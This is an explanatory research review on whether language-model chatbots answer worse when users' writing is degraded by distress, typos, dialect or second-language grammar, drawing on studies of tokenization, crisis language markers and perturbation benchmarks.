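# Do AI systems give worse answers to people whose writing degrades under distress?

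## The question and the ways writing could affect an answer

Large language models (LLMs) generate the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When someone asks a chatbot for help, the model usually has no information about their situation beyond what they typed. Panic, pain, little schooling or having learned the language late can make a person's writing worse. Researchers in computer science and medicine have studied whether people writing under these conditions get worse answers, but mostly in separate literatures and seldom with participants who were in distress.

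Take an invented message. A woman writes to a chatbot about her father:

> My father took his blood pressure tablets twice this morning by mistake. He is dizzy and his speech is slow. Should I call an ambulance, or can I wait and watch him?

Frightened and typing with one hand, she might have sent this:

> dad took his presure tabelts twice hes dizy n talkin slow idk what to do pls

A nurse would probably see the same emergency in both messages. Besides its misspellings, the second leaves out when he took the tablets, that it was an accident, and the choice she is weighing. The reply to it could mention the ambulance later, or offer comfort where she needed an instruction. It could ask whether the overdose was deliberate, which would be reasonable given what she wrote. It could also be just as good as the reply to the first message.

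### Five kinds of variation

Non-standard writing, meaning any writing that departs from edited standard English, covers at least five different things, and studies often run them together.

Surface errors are misspellings, missing punctuation, odd spacing and wrong capitals. They leave the wording intact, so a spellchecker could fix "tabelts" and "hes". Fragmented writing has missing words, broken sentences, or one thought spread over several short messages, and a spellchecker can't restore a missing phrase such as "by mistake". Second-language English often carries over grammar from the writer's first language, or simplifies it ("father take tablet two time"). A dialect is a rule-governed variety of a language, and its differences from the standard are not errors. In African American English, "his chest be hurting" means that it hurts regularly, which standard English needs an extra word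 to express. A model that treats the phrase as a mistake for "is hurting" loses the clinically relevant fact that the pain recurs. Emotional tone can be expressed in fully standard English, as in "I'm terrified, please help me".

One panicked message can contain all five, so an experiment has to pull them apart on purpose. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, put each test question to the models in four forms: clean, with second-language grammar, with typos, and with both. That lets them calculate an interaction:

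interaction = (loss from grammar + loss from typos) − loss from both together

Zero means that the two losses add up, and a positive number means that they overlap, perhaps because the grammar and the typos cause wrong answers to some of the same questions.

Other designs are looser. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made nine kinds of change to patients' messages. They used typos and extra spaces to represent, among others, patients with limited English, but second-language writing differs in many other ways. Their "colorful" rewrite was meant to change only the tone, but it also made the messages 10 to 15% longer. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, are more careful and split fluency into content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics. But their lowest setting for content calls for vague ideas, so some information may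 be lost along with the fluency.

### How a model reads a misspelled word

Before an LLM processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token becomes a list of numbers, and the model works on those. The most common method keeps frequent words whole and cuts up rare ones. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives the example of "Ostriches", which one tokenizer cuts into "O", "str", "ich" and "es".

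A misspelling turns a common word into a rare string. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of "young", which is a single token. Adding one letter to make "youneg" splits it into two tokens, "you" and "neg". Neither relates to age, and "you" is a common word with its own meaning.

How much a typo matters depends on the tokenizer. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, reports that tokenizers that keep whole words together tend to be more vulnerable to a single wrong character. Tokenizers that use smaller pieces split a word and its misspelling more similarly.

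Models can repair much of the damage. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2 7B, a small open model that processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, they checked whether the model's internal state at the last piece of a broken word matched the whole word. When they split correctly spelled words ("cats" into "ca" and "ts"), the match appeared at some layer for 93% of them. When they broke words with typos, by swapping, deleting or inserting a letter, it appeared for 66%, and the share matched at any single layer never got much above 40%.

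This method found no repair for about a third of misspelled words. That probably overstates the problem, because Llama 2 dates from 2023, and a model that misses one word can still work out a sentence like "Hes dizy n talkin slow" from the other words.

It is also unclear whether the harm comes from the splitting or from the wrong letters. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* found that models generally do better on texts in which no word gets split, but texts full of rare words, which tend to be split, may just be harder. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* controls for splitting by comparing the typo with the correctly spelled word forced into the same number of pieces ("y" and "oung"), so that only the letters differ.

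### Four routes to a worse answer

The most obvious possibility is that typos break up the tokens and the model misreads the request. If that is the problem, answers should get worse as the number of errors grows, and worst when an error falls on an important word, such as the name of a drug. Correcting only the spelling should remove the effect. A human reader who can understand the message despite the typos should give the same answer as they would to the corrected version.

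The second route is missing information. The model may read the message correctly and still answer badly because the message no longer mentions that the double dose was an accident. If this is the cause, human experts should also answer badly, and correcting the spelling should not help. Supplying the missing fact should help even if the spelling stays poor.

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had physicians and models judge the same patient cases in original and altered form, and no physician saw two versions of one case. The researchers then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation was the same for both versions. Some models still lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy on those cases, which is hard to explain by lost content. The researchers point out that this isn't quite proof, because two texts can lead to the same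 yes-or-no recommendation without being clinically equivalent.

A model might also infer who is writing and treat that person differently. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) study implicit personalization, in which a model infers a user's demographic traits from subtle cues in the conversation. Formality can be one of these cues. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short handwritten answers to their writers, and three of the models attributed a 17-year-old's formal paragraph to an adult at least 80% of the time. With only three texts, the study shows that models can make this mistake but provides little evidence of how often they do. Typos might similarly lead a model to infer that a writer is young or poorly educated.

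The cleanest test of this third route changes only the information the model is given about the person asking. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed a short biography before otherwise identical multiple-choice questions. If the answers get worse, misspellings in the question cannot be the reason.

Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Native Design Bias*, collected real prompts from native and non-native writers of English, then told the models whether the writer was a native speaker, truthfully in one condition and falsely in another. If answer quality follows the label regardless of who wrote the prompt, as it did for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the label is causing the difference. This design doesn't show that a model would infer the same thing about a writer from bad spelling alone. To detect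 such inferences, Neplenbroek and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity which group it had assigned the user to. A probe can detect the inference, but it doesn't show that the inference made the answer worse.

The last route is mirroring. Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau (2025), in *Language Style Matching in Large Language Models*, describe style matching between people as a subconscious alignment of linguistic style. A chatbot that mirrored its users would give a short, disordered answer to a short, disordered question, or an alarmed answer to a frantic one. Its replies would vary in style with the messages, while their facts stayed correct.

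The little evidence available suggests that some features of a prompt's writing carry over into the reply and others don't. Zhou and colleagues found that replies picked up a prompt's weak organisation and vocabulary but not its misspellings. Mood seems to carry over less, at least in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025), where GPT-4 gave neutral or positive replies to most negatively worded prompts, by its own rating of the replies' tone.

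These routes can operate together. A misspelled drug name may both split into unfamiliar tokens and suggest something about the writer's schooling. If a study reports only that accuracy fell after typos were added, we can't tell whether the model misread the text or reacted to who it inferred the writer was. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports lower average accuracy when the same questions are written in dialect, which could also come from either unfamiliar grammar or a stereotype.

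### What counts as a worse answer

Response quality here means how accurate, complete, safe and usable an answer is. Each study measures some of these qualities, and one can change without the others changing.

Accuracy is the easiest to score, especially when a question has one right option. Refusals need to be counted separately from wrong answers. Both lower the score, but after a refusal the woman with the dizzy father at least knows to look elsewhere. Poole-Dayan and colleagues mark every reply as correct, incorrect or refused, and they also check the tone of the refusals for condescending or mocking language.

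An answer can also be accurate but thin. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore score completeness and actionability (whether the reply gives concrete next steps) separately from factual accuracy in *MIRA*, a test built from low-risk health questions. They found that answers were accurate but thin when they phrased a question in less technical, less structured language. Their questions exclude suicide, self-harm and acute crises, so the result comes from calmer situations.

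In a reply to a medical message, the urgency of the advice may matter most. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina and colleagues reduce each reply to three yes-or-no questions: should the patient manage at home, should the patient see a clinician, and does the patient need a test or some other medical resource? A reduced-care error occurs when the changed message makes the model wrongly recommend less care than it did for the original. *Sense and Sensitivity* separately counts mistakes in the other direction, which lead to needless visits and tests. For the father, though, a reduced-care error would be far worse.

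The quality of an answer also depends on recognition of risk, meaning whether the reply picks up a danger that the writer did not name. For example, slow speech might mean a stroke, or a double dose might have been deliberate. Recognizing such risks may matter most for someone in crisis, but a multiple-choice exam question cannot score it.

### Paired tests, resampling and model judges

Most of the experiments are paired tests. A researcher takes a message, changes it (a perturbation), sends both versions to the model and compares the replies. Because each message serves as its own control, differences in topic or severity of illness cannot explain the result.

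Ordinary randomness can, however. An LLM usually picks each next token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Send the woman's clean message twice and the advice may differ. Baseline resampling measures this by running the unchanged message again. Suppose that the advice changes in 12 of 100 cases when a researcher adds typos, and in 5 of 100 when the researcher merely repeats the original. Then the typos account for about 7:

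excess change = share of cases where original and altered message get different advice − share where two runs of the original get different advice

Gourabathina and colleagues sampled the replies three times and reported their 2025 results as differences of this kind. A study that omits the subtraction will count changes that would have happened anyway as effects of the typos. Some researchers try to suppress the randomness instead. *Sense and Sensitivity* takes a majority vote over three runs, and Xu and colleagues set the temperature to zero.

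Advice can also change without becoming less accurate overall. If typos switch five patients from right advice to wrong and another five from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same, but ten people have received different advice. It is useful to measure both accuracy and how often advice changes.

Researchers usually grade replies with a model judge, a language model that scores other models' answers against a written guide. Xu and colleagues, who had 43,200 replies to grade, checked their judge against human annotators on about 230 replies. On completeness, actionability and loss of medical substance, the judge gave exactly the human score 73 to 83% of the time and was almost never more than one point away on a five-point scale. Open-ended writing is harder to grade. The judge that Zhou and colleagues used had a correlation of 0.55 with the average of two human raters, where 1 would be perfect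 agreement in ranking.

Random errors by a judge mostly make a real difference harder to see. Errors that depend on how the message is written are a bigger worry, because a judge might misread a garbled message and then mark down a good reply to it. Zhou and colleagues guard against this by giving the judge a clean reference version of the request. The 2025 experiments on patients' messages are more vulnerable to this problem. One small model, Llama 3 8B, rewrote the messages for four of the nine changes and extracted the recommendations from the replies, and it was also one of the four models tested. The researchers checked its work by hand, but some of the change they measured could still come from how it read the replies.

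## How people write when they are in distress

The woman in the invented message misspells "pressure" because she is frightened. Researchers have rarely measured this effect of fear on writing, though it seems obvious. They have mostly studied which words depressed, anxious and suicidal people choose, and have seldom counted those people's spelling mistakes or missing words.

Linguists separate formal features of language, such as grammar, syntax and tempo, from content features, meaning vocabulary and word choice (Efe, Baldofski and colleagues, *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service*, 2024). "I'm sorry that I always ruin everything" contains several words that people in crisis tend to use more than others do, but it is a complete, error-free sentence that any current chatbot can read. Such word choices don't break up tokens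 or leave out facts, though they could still affect an answer by changing the tone of the reply or what the model infers about the writer. But studies of word choice can't justify an experiment that inserts typos into test messages, even though they are the obvious citation for the claim that distress changes writing.

### The words people choose

A crisis marker is a feature of language that people at risk of suicide or in acute distress use more often than others do. Researchers usually look for them with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that uses a dictionary to calculate the percentage of words in a text that belong to categories such as negative emotion or first-person pronouns.

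Efe and colleagues analysed the messages of 6,962 users of krisenchat, a German chat counselling service for children and young adults. The average user was about 17. Counsellors had noted psychiatric symptoms, such as depression or suicidal thoughts, for about 70% of users. The researchers compared these users with the rest, who had written about troubles such as bullying, family problems or lovesickness. Presumably nearly everyone in both groups was in some distress, which makes markers of distress in the writing harder to find than in a comparison with calm writers.

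Users with symptoms wrote more "I" words (including "me" and "my"), more negations and more negative emotion words, and fewer "we" words. Each extra percentage point of "I" words multiplied the odds of symptoms by 1.05, and each extra point of "we" words multiplied them by 0.39. These figures aren't directly comparable, because "we" words made up only 0.43% of the average user's text, so a full percentage point is a huge change. An increase of one standard deviation (the typical spread between users) went with about 45% lower odds of symptoms for "we" words and about 13% higher odds for "I" words. Suicidal thoughts correlated most strongly with negations, but that correlation was 0.18, too weak to infer much about any one person.

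Absolutist words, such as "always", "totally" and "completely", are regarded as a better marker of distress. *In an Absolute State* (Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone, 2018) counted 19 of them in posts by more than 6,400 members of 63 English-language internet forums. They made up 0.97% of the text in control forums, which included forums for parents, students and people with asthma, diabetes or cancer. The share was 1.45% in forums on anxiety and on depression, and 1.80% in forums on suicidal thoughts.

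The published effect sizes for these gaps are exceptionally large for psychology, at more than three standard deviations, apparently because they compare the averages of whole forums, which vary little. Individual members varied by about one percentage point, so the gap between a typical member of a suicide forum and a typical control member is slightly less than one standard deviation. In a 100-word message, that is the difference between one absolutist word and two.

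These words also probably don't indicate distress in general. Members of the cancer forums used them no more than the other control groups did, though many must have been frightened. The share was about 1.1% on forums for post-traumatic stress disorder and schizophrenia, well below that on the depression forums. It was still 1.31% on forums for people who felt they had recovered from depression, where the posts were largely cheerful. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone suggest that absolutist thinking may be a lasting vulnerability or a scar left by an episode of depression. In either case, a woman with no history of depression whose father suddenly falls ill might show no sign of it.

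What people talk about separates suicidal from otherwise distressed users somewhat better. Grimland, Liberman and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for suicide risk detection*, searched 17,564 Hebrew chats from Sahar, an Israeli crisis helpline, for phrases from 20 psychological themes. Users had expressed suicidal thoughts in 3,097 of the chats. Mentions of an earlier suicide attempt and expressions of hopelessness were the strongest predictors for both sexes, with odds ratios between 1.24 and 1.29. Loneliness predicted risk among women but not men. The resulting classifier found 48% of the suicidal chats, and 73% of the chats it flagged were suicidal. It matched only set phrases and their common variants, so it would have missed a key phrase with an unusual typo.

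### The apology experiment

All of these studies compare people who already differ in many ways, so they can't show that a state of mind caused the words. *Apologies in Crisis* (Ishikawa, Oyama and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that can. Apologies are common in suicide notes, and a leading theory holds that people become suicidal when they feel both that they don't belong and that they burden others. The experiment tested whether inducing those feelings would make people apologise in writing.

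Researchers recruited 120 Japanese university students and told each one that they were playing a simple online letter-matching game with two teammates, who were actually simulated by a computer. After each of six rounds, the student saw the team's scores and wrote a short message to each teammate. Half the students saw falsely low scores and got increasingly critical replies. The other half saw scores as good as their teammates' or better and got encouraging replies.

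The researchers dropped 38 students who saw through the setup and one whose equipment failed. Among the remaining 81, apologies appeared in 34% of messages in the harsh condition and 2% in the friendly one, a difference of 1.65 standard deviations. Within the harsh condition, students who felt like more of a burden apologised more often, but feeling excluded made no clear difference.

This is a very large effect of a momentary state on what people write. But the students had just learned that they were letting their team down, and people normally apologise in that situation. They were not selected for suicide risk, and Ishikawa and colleagues acknowledge that apologies don't directly indicate it. It is also unclear whether someone who feels like a burden to other people would apologise to a chatbot.

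### Where the markers fail

If "I" words reveal a crisis, a person should use more of them as the crisis approaches. *Conceptualization From the Sensors to Suicide-Related Outcomes* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies that used data from phones or wearable devices to track suicide risk, and only one tested self-focus. In that study, Glenn and colleagues (2020) compared text messages from 33 young adults in the two weeks before a suicide attempt with the same people's messages from other periods. Anger words rose and positive emotion words fell more steeply before attempts than in other periods. Growth in "I" words did not distinguish the weeks before an attempt from other periods, even those of good mood. A study of 33 people could easily have missed a small effect, so this is weak evidence against the marker. It is also one of the few findings about change within a person,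 which is what a chatbot would need to notice.

The other two text studies in the review don't add much. The first, with 26 people, found no link between suicidal episodes and either texting at night or words about sleep. The second used screenshots from the phones of 79 people and found correlations of 0.05 to 0.07 between risk-related wording on the screen and suicidal thoughts.

In *Can acute suicidality be predicted by Instagram data?*, Brown, Bendig and colleagues (2019) came closer to isolating the acute state. They interviewed 52 young Instagram users by chat, all of whom had posted pictures of self-injury and had been suicidal at some point. On the day of the interview, 25 were having suicidal thoughts and 27 were not. In the interviews, the first group used more negative emotion words (1.95% against 1.57%, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations) and about the same share of pronouns.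 The two groups' Instagram captions from the previous month showed no difference.

So a marker can appear when someone answers questions about suicide but be missing from their other writing. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives* (2026) also found that markers depend on the topic, linking depressive symptoms to the way people told negative memories but not positive ones. Someone in crisis who asks a chatbot a practical question, such as one about a drug dose, may not use any of the typical words.

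Some markers also depend on the language. Chinese and Korean speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence, so they use fewer "I" words. *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* reports that "I" words played no important role in detecting depression. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* (2025) found no link between "I" words and the severity of depression in Korean speech.

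### Depression markers and race

In English, the link between depression and the use of "I" words looked secure until recently. *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection*, a review of reviews, describes the link as fairly weak but well replicated. It cites a meta-analysis that found the link equally across age groups, in both genders, and in public and private writing.

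Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, tested whether these markers hold for both Black and White Americans. Their 868 participants, half Black and half White and matched by age and gender, filled in a standard depression questionnaire and shared their Facebook posts. White participants with more severe depression used more "I" words. Among Black participants, "I" words had no relation to depression. The same was true of several kinds of negative language, including words of self-criticism, worthlessness and despair.

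They then trained models to predict depression severity from the posts. When a model was trained and tested on White participants, its predictions had a 0.39 correlation with the questionnaire scores. When the same model was tested on Black participants, the correlation fell to 0.13. The predictions therefore explained about 15% of the variation in scores among White participants and less than 2% among Black participants. A model trained only on Black participants' posts did no better on other Black participants (0.13 again), which suggests that the drop was not caused by training on White participants.

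Collecting more diverse training data is the usual remedy for a gap like this in systems that detect distress from wording, but it didn't work at this scale. Black participants also used more "I" words overall, whatever their level of depression. A system that flagged users above a fixed rate of "I" words would therefore flag more Black users who were well, and would be no better than chance at identifying which Black users were depressed.

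De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, objects that the result may have more to do with Facebook than with the language of Black Americans. Facebook posts are public, and people who expect prejudice have good reason to hide signs of mental illness there. They may be more open in private, including with a chatbot. De Freitas adds that one of the models was old and trained only on books and Wikipedia, so a current model might understand the posts better.

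The point about privacy seems right to me as far as it goes, and only a study of private messages could settle it.

The point about old models is weaker, because the finding on "I" words comes from simple word counts, which don't depend on any model. Until someone runs that study, it would be unwise to assume that a chatbot can recognise distress from word choice equally well in everyone.

Word counts also ignore context. *Looking for Razors and Needles in a Haystack* (Ptaszynski, Zasko-Zielinska and colleagues, 2021) studied suicidal posts on Reddit and noted that gaming channels are full of words about death. In the data, such words indicated a suicidal post only when combined with certain other features, such as first-person pronouns or informal language.

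### Typing under stress

Evidence on the form of distressed writing comes mostly from studies of typing. Carlier, Niemeijer and colleagues (2022), in *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language*, gave young Dutch speakers a custom phone keyboard for two weeks and asked them to rate their mood ten times a day. They analyzed what 59 people typed in the hour around each rating, 3,929 hours in total. They compared each person with themselves at other times, so lasting differences between people could not explain the result.

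When people felt more stressed, they wrote more words and used "I" more often. Their typing speed and their use of the backspace key didn't detectably change. People also wrote more, and in more separate entries, when they felt less happy. This doesn't fit the idea that distressed people send a few broken words, though the extra entries might mean that people were splitting up their thoughts. All the significant correlations were between 0.05 and 0.10, so mood accounted for at most 1% of the variation.

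These were ordinary days, however, with an average stress rating of 27 out of 100. Panic might affect typing in ways that mild stress does not. Carlier and colleagues also didn't count misspellings, and backspaces are a poor substitute. Earlier research had led the team to expect faster typing and fewer backspaces under stress, but fewer backspaces could mean that people make fewer mistakes or that they leave more of them uncorrected.

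Studies of mood disorders find clearer differences, although these disorders last for weeks or years. *Diagnostic accuracy of keystroke dynamics as digital biomarkers for fine motor decline* (2022), a meta-analysis, describes research in which people with bipolar disorder had more words autocorrected by their phones in depressive states and used the backspace key more in manic states. The suggested explanations are poor concentration in depression and trouble holding back errors in mania.

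*Digital Phenotypes of Mobile Keyboard Backspace Rates and Their Associations With Symptoms* (2024) reports on 128 adults who used a research keyboard for up to four weeks. The plain backspace rate did not differ between participant groups, but backspacing patterns that a statistical model derived from the data were associated with depression, mania and some individual symptoms.

*Assessment of cognitive function in bipolar disorder with passive smartphone keystroke metadata* (2025) compared 18 people with bipolar disorder and 12 without it. The people with bipolar disorder typed much less regularly, by 1.28 standard deviations. Problems with thinking and planning often persist between episodes, so their irregular typing may be a lasting trait rather than a sign of a current crisis.

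### What reaches the recipient

A chatbot receives only the finished text, with no record of how long someone held down a key or how often they deleted a word. If phones autocorrect more words when their owners are depressed, depressed people probably make more typing errors, and the phone corrects many of them before the message is sent.

*Texting Teens in Transition* coded errors in text messages between teenagers and nurses. It found only two spelling errors, and the researchers attributed the low number to spellcheck and autocorrect. Typing errors appeared in 11 of the teenagers' messages and 5 of the nurses'. Over a third of the typing errors were wrong words, some of which autocorrect had missed. Grammatical errors were common on both sides. The teenagers weren't in crisis, so the study can't show how many errors a panicked person would make.

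It suggests that missing words would remain after autocorrection, as would the occasional wrong correction, such as "tables" for "tabelts". The tokenizer handles "tables" like any other word, so the model has no misspelling to repair and has to detect the error from the rest of the sentence.

Counselling chats also give some idea of how people split up their messages. Going by the totals that Efe and colleagues report, krisenchat users sent about 25 messages per session, each about 13 words long. In *Predicting Mental Health Status in Remote and Rural Farming Communities* (Antoniou, Estival and colleagues, 2022), 270 rural Australians sent an average of 11 messages per text counselling session. Neither study has a comparison group of calm people, and most people write short messages in a chat. Splitting up a message could still cause trouble with a chatbot, which usually answers as soon as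 the first part arrives, while a human counsellor can wait for the rest.

Brown and colleagues did measure one aspect of form, readability, in the interviews of people who were suicidal at the time. They used a formula based on the length of sentences and words, in which higher scores mean easier text. The acutely suicidal group scored 65 and the other group 60, a difference that could easily be chance. An earlier study of mental health forums had linked poor readability to later suicidal thoughts, so the evidence conflicts. The formula is also badly suited to the question. It doesn't account for spelling or missing words, and it can rate fragmented writing as very readable because broken-off sentences are short.

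There are hints that syntax changes too. Efe and colleagues cite research in which people with depressive symptoms used fewer complex constructions, such as adverbial phrases, perhaps because these take more mental effort. The simpler sentences are still well formed, so a model should have no trouble with them. Ptaszynski and colleagues found that words about death stopped indicating a suicidal post when apostrophes appeared alongside them. People in crisis may leave apostrophes out, or posts about someone else's death ("my friend's funeral") may tend to contain one.

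None of these studies measured misspellings, missing words or vocabulary range in messages from people in crisis. Some of their methods would have hidden such problems anyway. LIWC skips misspelled words that aren't in its dictionary. Antoniou and colleagues removed punctuation and capital letters before their analysis and dropped the third of sessions in which the client wrote fewer than 30 words. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone accepted only posts of at least 100 words in continuous prose. The frightened woman's 16-word message about her father would have been too short for either study.

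## Experiments that add errors to clean text

Hardly anyone has collected misspelled messages from people in crisis, so researchers usually add errors to clean text. They take questions with known answers, use a program to add the errors, and count how many more questions the model gets wrong than before.

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites PromptRobust, a set of tests from 2023, for the finding that small changes such as typos can lower performance by roughly 20 to 33%. But PromptRobust used adversarial errors, which means that software searched for the changes most likely to make the model fail. A frightened person's typos aren't selected that way. The models tested were also much weaker than current ones. Later experiments mostly use random errors, and their results range from almost no loss to losses as large as PromptRobust's.

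### Second-language grammar and typos together

Someone who learned English late and is typing in a hurry may make both learners' grammar mistakes and typos. Liu and colleagues tested whether the two together do more or less harm than you'd expect from the effect of each alone. They used GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two small, older open models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B.

The study added grammar errors with Trans-EnV, a tool that rewrites standard English the way a learner with a given first language might write it. It covered eight first languages at beginner level, a level chosen partly to make the effect as visible as possible. It added typos with MulTypo, a program from *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). MulTypo replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds or drops a letter, or swaps two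 letters, and it changes long words more often than short ones. A rate of 10% means about one typo for every ten words.

Liu and colleagues used error rates of 10, 40 and 70%. For comparison, three of the 16 words (19%) in the invented message about the father's tablets are misspelled ("presure", "tabelts" and "dizy"), not counting casual forms such as "hes" and "pls".

The clearest results come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of school and university subjects. GPT-5.2 got 85.7% of the clean questions right. When the questions were in the English of an Arabic-speaking beginner, it got 68.8%, a loss of 16.9 points. Typos at the 70% rate, without the grammar changes, brought it down to 80.8%, a loss of 4.9 points. With both, it scored 64.1%, a loss of 21.6 points. The interaction (the two separate losses minus the joint loss) is therefore:

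(16.9 + 4.9) − 21.6 = 0.2 points

So the combined loss is almost exactly the sum of the two separate losses. The same calculation for all eight languages and three typo rates gives values between −1.3 and 1.4 points, averaging about zero.

Liu and colleagues, however, report an average interaction of about 0.108 (10.8 points) for GPT-5.2 on MMLU and describe it as a strong overlap between the two losses. If their table of scores is correct, this figure must be wrong.

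The reported interaction for LLaMA-3-8B is similar, at 0.112. This one does follow from the table, but only because LLaMA's clean score is suspicious. It is 69.2%, the same as Qwen's, and it falls by 10.5 points at the lowest typo rate. When the questions are already in second-language English, the same typos lower LLaMA's score by about one point. Perhaps someone copied Qwen's score into LLaMA's row, or the clean score came from a different setup. If LLaMA's real clean score was nearer 60%, its average interaction would be about 2 points, compared with 0.4 for Qwen and 1.3 for DeepSeek, whose scores look sound.

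The MMLU results therefore provide no good evidence that the losses overlap much, so people with both problems would face nearly the full loss from each. The average interaction was also almost exactly zero on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, though it varied more from case to case. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text, the losses overlapped slightly.

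Grammar errors did more harm than typos on all three tests. Averaged over the eight languages, they lowered GPT-5.2's MMLU score by about 15 points, while typos at the 10% rate lowered it by less than one. Some of the 15-point drop may come from information lost in the rewriting, which would lower a human expert's score too. Putting an exam question about law or chemistry into beginner's English could easily blur a condition on which the answer depends. Liu and colleagues rely on Trans-EnV to preserve the meaning, and they report no test of whether people could still answer the rewritten questions.

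### When the model has to write a reply

Liu and colleagues also used three tests in which the model writes freely, which is closer to how people in distress use chatbots than answering multiple-choice questions is. In IFEval, a program checks whether the reply follows explicit instructions, such as a minimum length. In MT-Bench, GPT-4o scores the replies in short conversations. In AlpacaFarm, GPT-4o chooses between the model's reply and a reference answer, and the score is the share of comparisons the model wins.

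Each cell below gives the loss from second-language grammar first and the loss from typos at the 70% rate second.

| Model | IFEval (percentage points) | MT-Bench (judge's points) | AlpacaFarm (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.1 / 25.5 | 0.47 / 0.22 | 6.4 / 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.6 / 19.2 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 9.4 / 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5 / 13.3 | 0.29 / 0.52 | 5.4 / 5.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 5.8 / 18.3 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 9.6 / 11.5 |

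Typos did more harm than grammatical errors in eight of these twelve comparisons, including all four on IFEval. GPT-5.2 passed 78% of IFEval's checks with clean instructions and 53% with heavy typos. The same typo rate lowered its MMLU score by only 5 points.

A plausible reason is that a multiple-choice question lists the right answer among the options, which helps the model work out what a garbled word meant, while an instruction such as "use at least three paragraphs" provides no such help. Part of the drop may also come from how the tasks are scored. Some IFEval tasks require a particular keyword, and a model that copies a misspelled keyword from the prompt would presumably fail the check.

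The two kinds of damage interact inconsistently on these tests. With both, GPT-5.2 lost about 0.2 points more on MT-Bench than the sum of its separate losses, but about 8 percentage points less on IFEval. Liu and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 1, which can make answers vary a lot between runs, and they don't report running the same prompt repeatedly. I wouldn't conclude much from these differences.

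Typos also seem to make models worse at following instructions in translation. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026) added errors to the request to translate but left the text for translation clean. They tested six models on three language pairs. The translations mostly stayed stable, but the models more often repeated the source sentence, added remarks that the prompt had told them to leave out, or replied in the wrong language. An automatic test penalises all of these failures. A user might not mind an extra explanation, but a reply in the wrong language could be useless.

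In the same experiment, translation quality fell fairly consistently as spelling errors moved the prompt further from the original (correlation 0.49). The correlation was only 0.18 for the simplified phrasing typical of learners, and one of the four prompts worked better with that phrasing. This looks like the opposite of the MMLU result, where grammar errors caused most of the decline.

The results probably differ because the researchers rewrote different parts of the prompt. A clumsy request to "make this text in Chinese" is still complete, and the source text is intact. In an exam question, the rewriting alters the facts that the model needs. A distressed person's message usually contains both a request and the facts of the situation, so clumsy phrasing may be harmless in the request but lead to a worse answer when it affects the facts.

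Schmidtová and colleagues also found that the choice of prompt affected translation quality more than most realistic errors did. A well-worded request with spelling mistakes could therefore get a better translation than a badly worded one without any.

### Real requests at different levels of fluency

Zhou and colleagues started from requests that people had sent to chatbots, whereas the earlier tests used questions written by researchers or examiners. They had a model translate Chinese requests into English at controlled levels of fluency to create FABLE, a dataset of 190,911 versions. All the requests involve writing, such as drafting an email, summarising an argument or editing a text. They gave the same 5,000 versions to 34 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), and a judge model rated each reply from 1 to 5.

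FABLE scores each aspect of a prompt's fluency from 1 to 4. A one-point increase in one aspect was associated with an increase of 0.04 to 0.14 points in reply quality. Zhou and colleagues calculate that a tenfold increase in model size was associated with an increase of about 0.21 points. By that standard, losing one point on one aspect of fluency is like switching to a model roughly 1.5 to 5 times smaller.

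This makes the effect sound larger than it is, because size mattered little in these tasks. A user wouldn't notice a difference of 0.14 points in a single reply. But weak writing is often weak in several ways at once. If the effects simply add up, a prompt at the bottom of all four scales in the main analysis would get a reply about 0.8 to 1.4 points worse than a prompt at the top, which a user might well notice.

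The reliability of these figures depends on the judges. Two people who rated 100 of the replies agreed fairly well on overall quality (0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The judge model's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the average of their ratings. These are different statistics and can't be compared exactly, but the judge model is probably less reliable than a human rater. A second judge model scored fluency. On 656 essays by learners of English, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the writers' known proficiency. Errors in the fluency scores make it hard to tell which aspect of the writing caused an effect, especially because prompts that are weak in one aspect tend to be weak in others.

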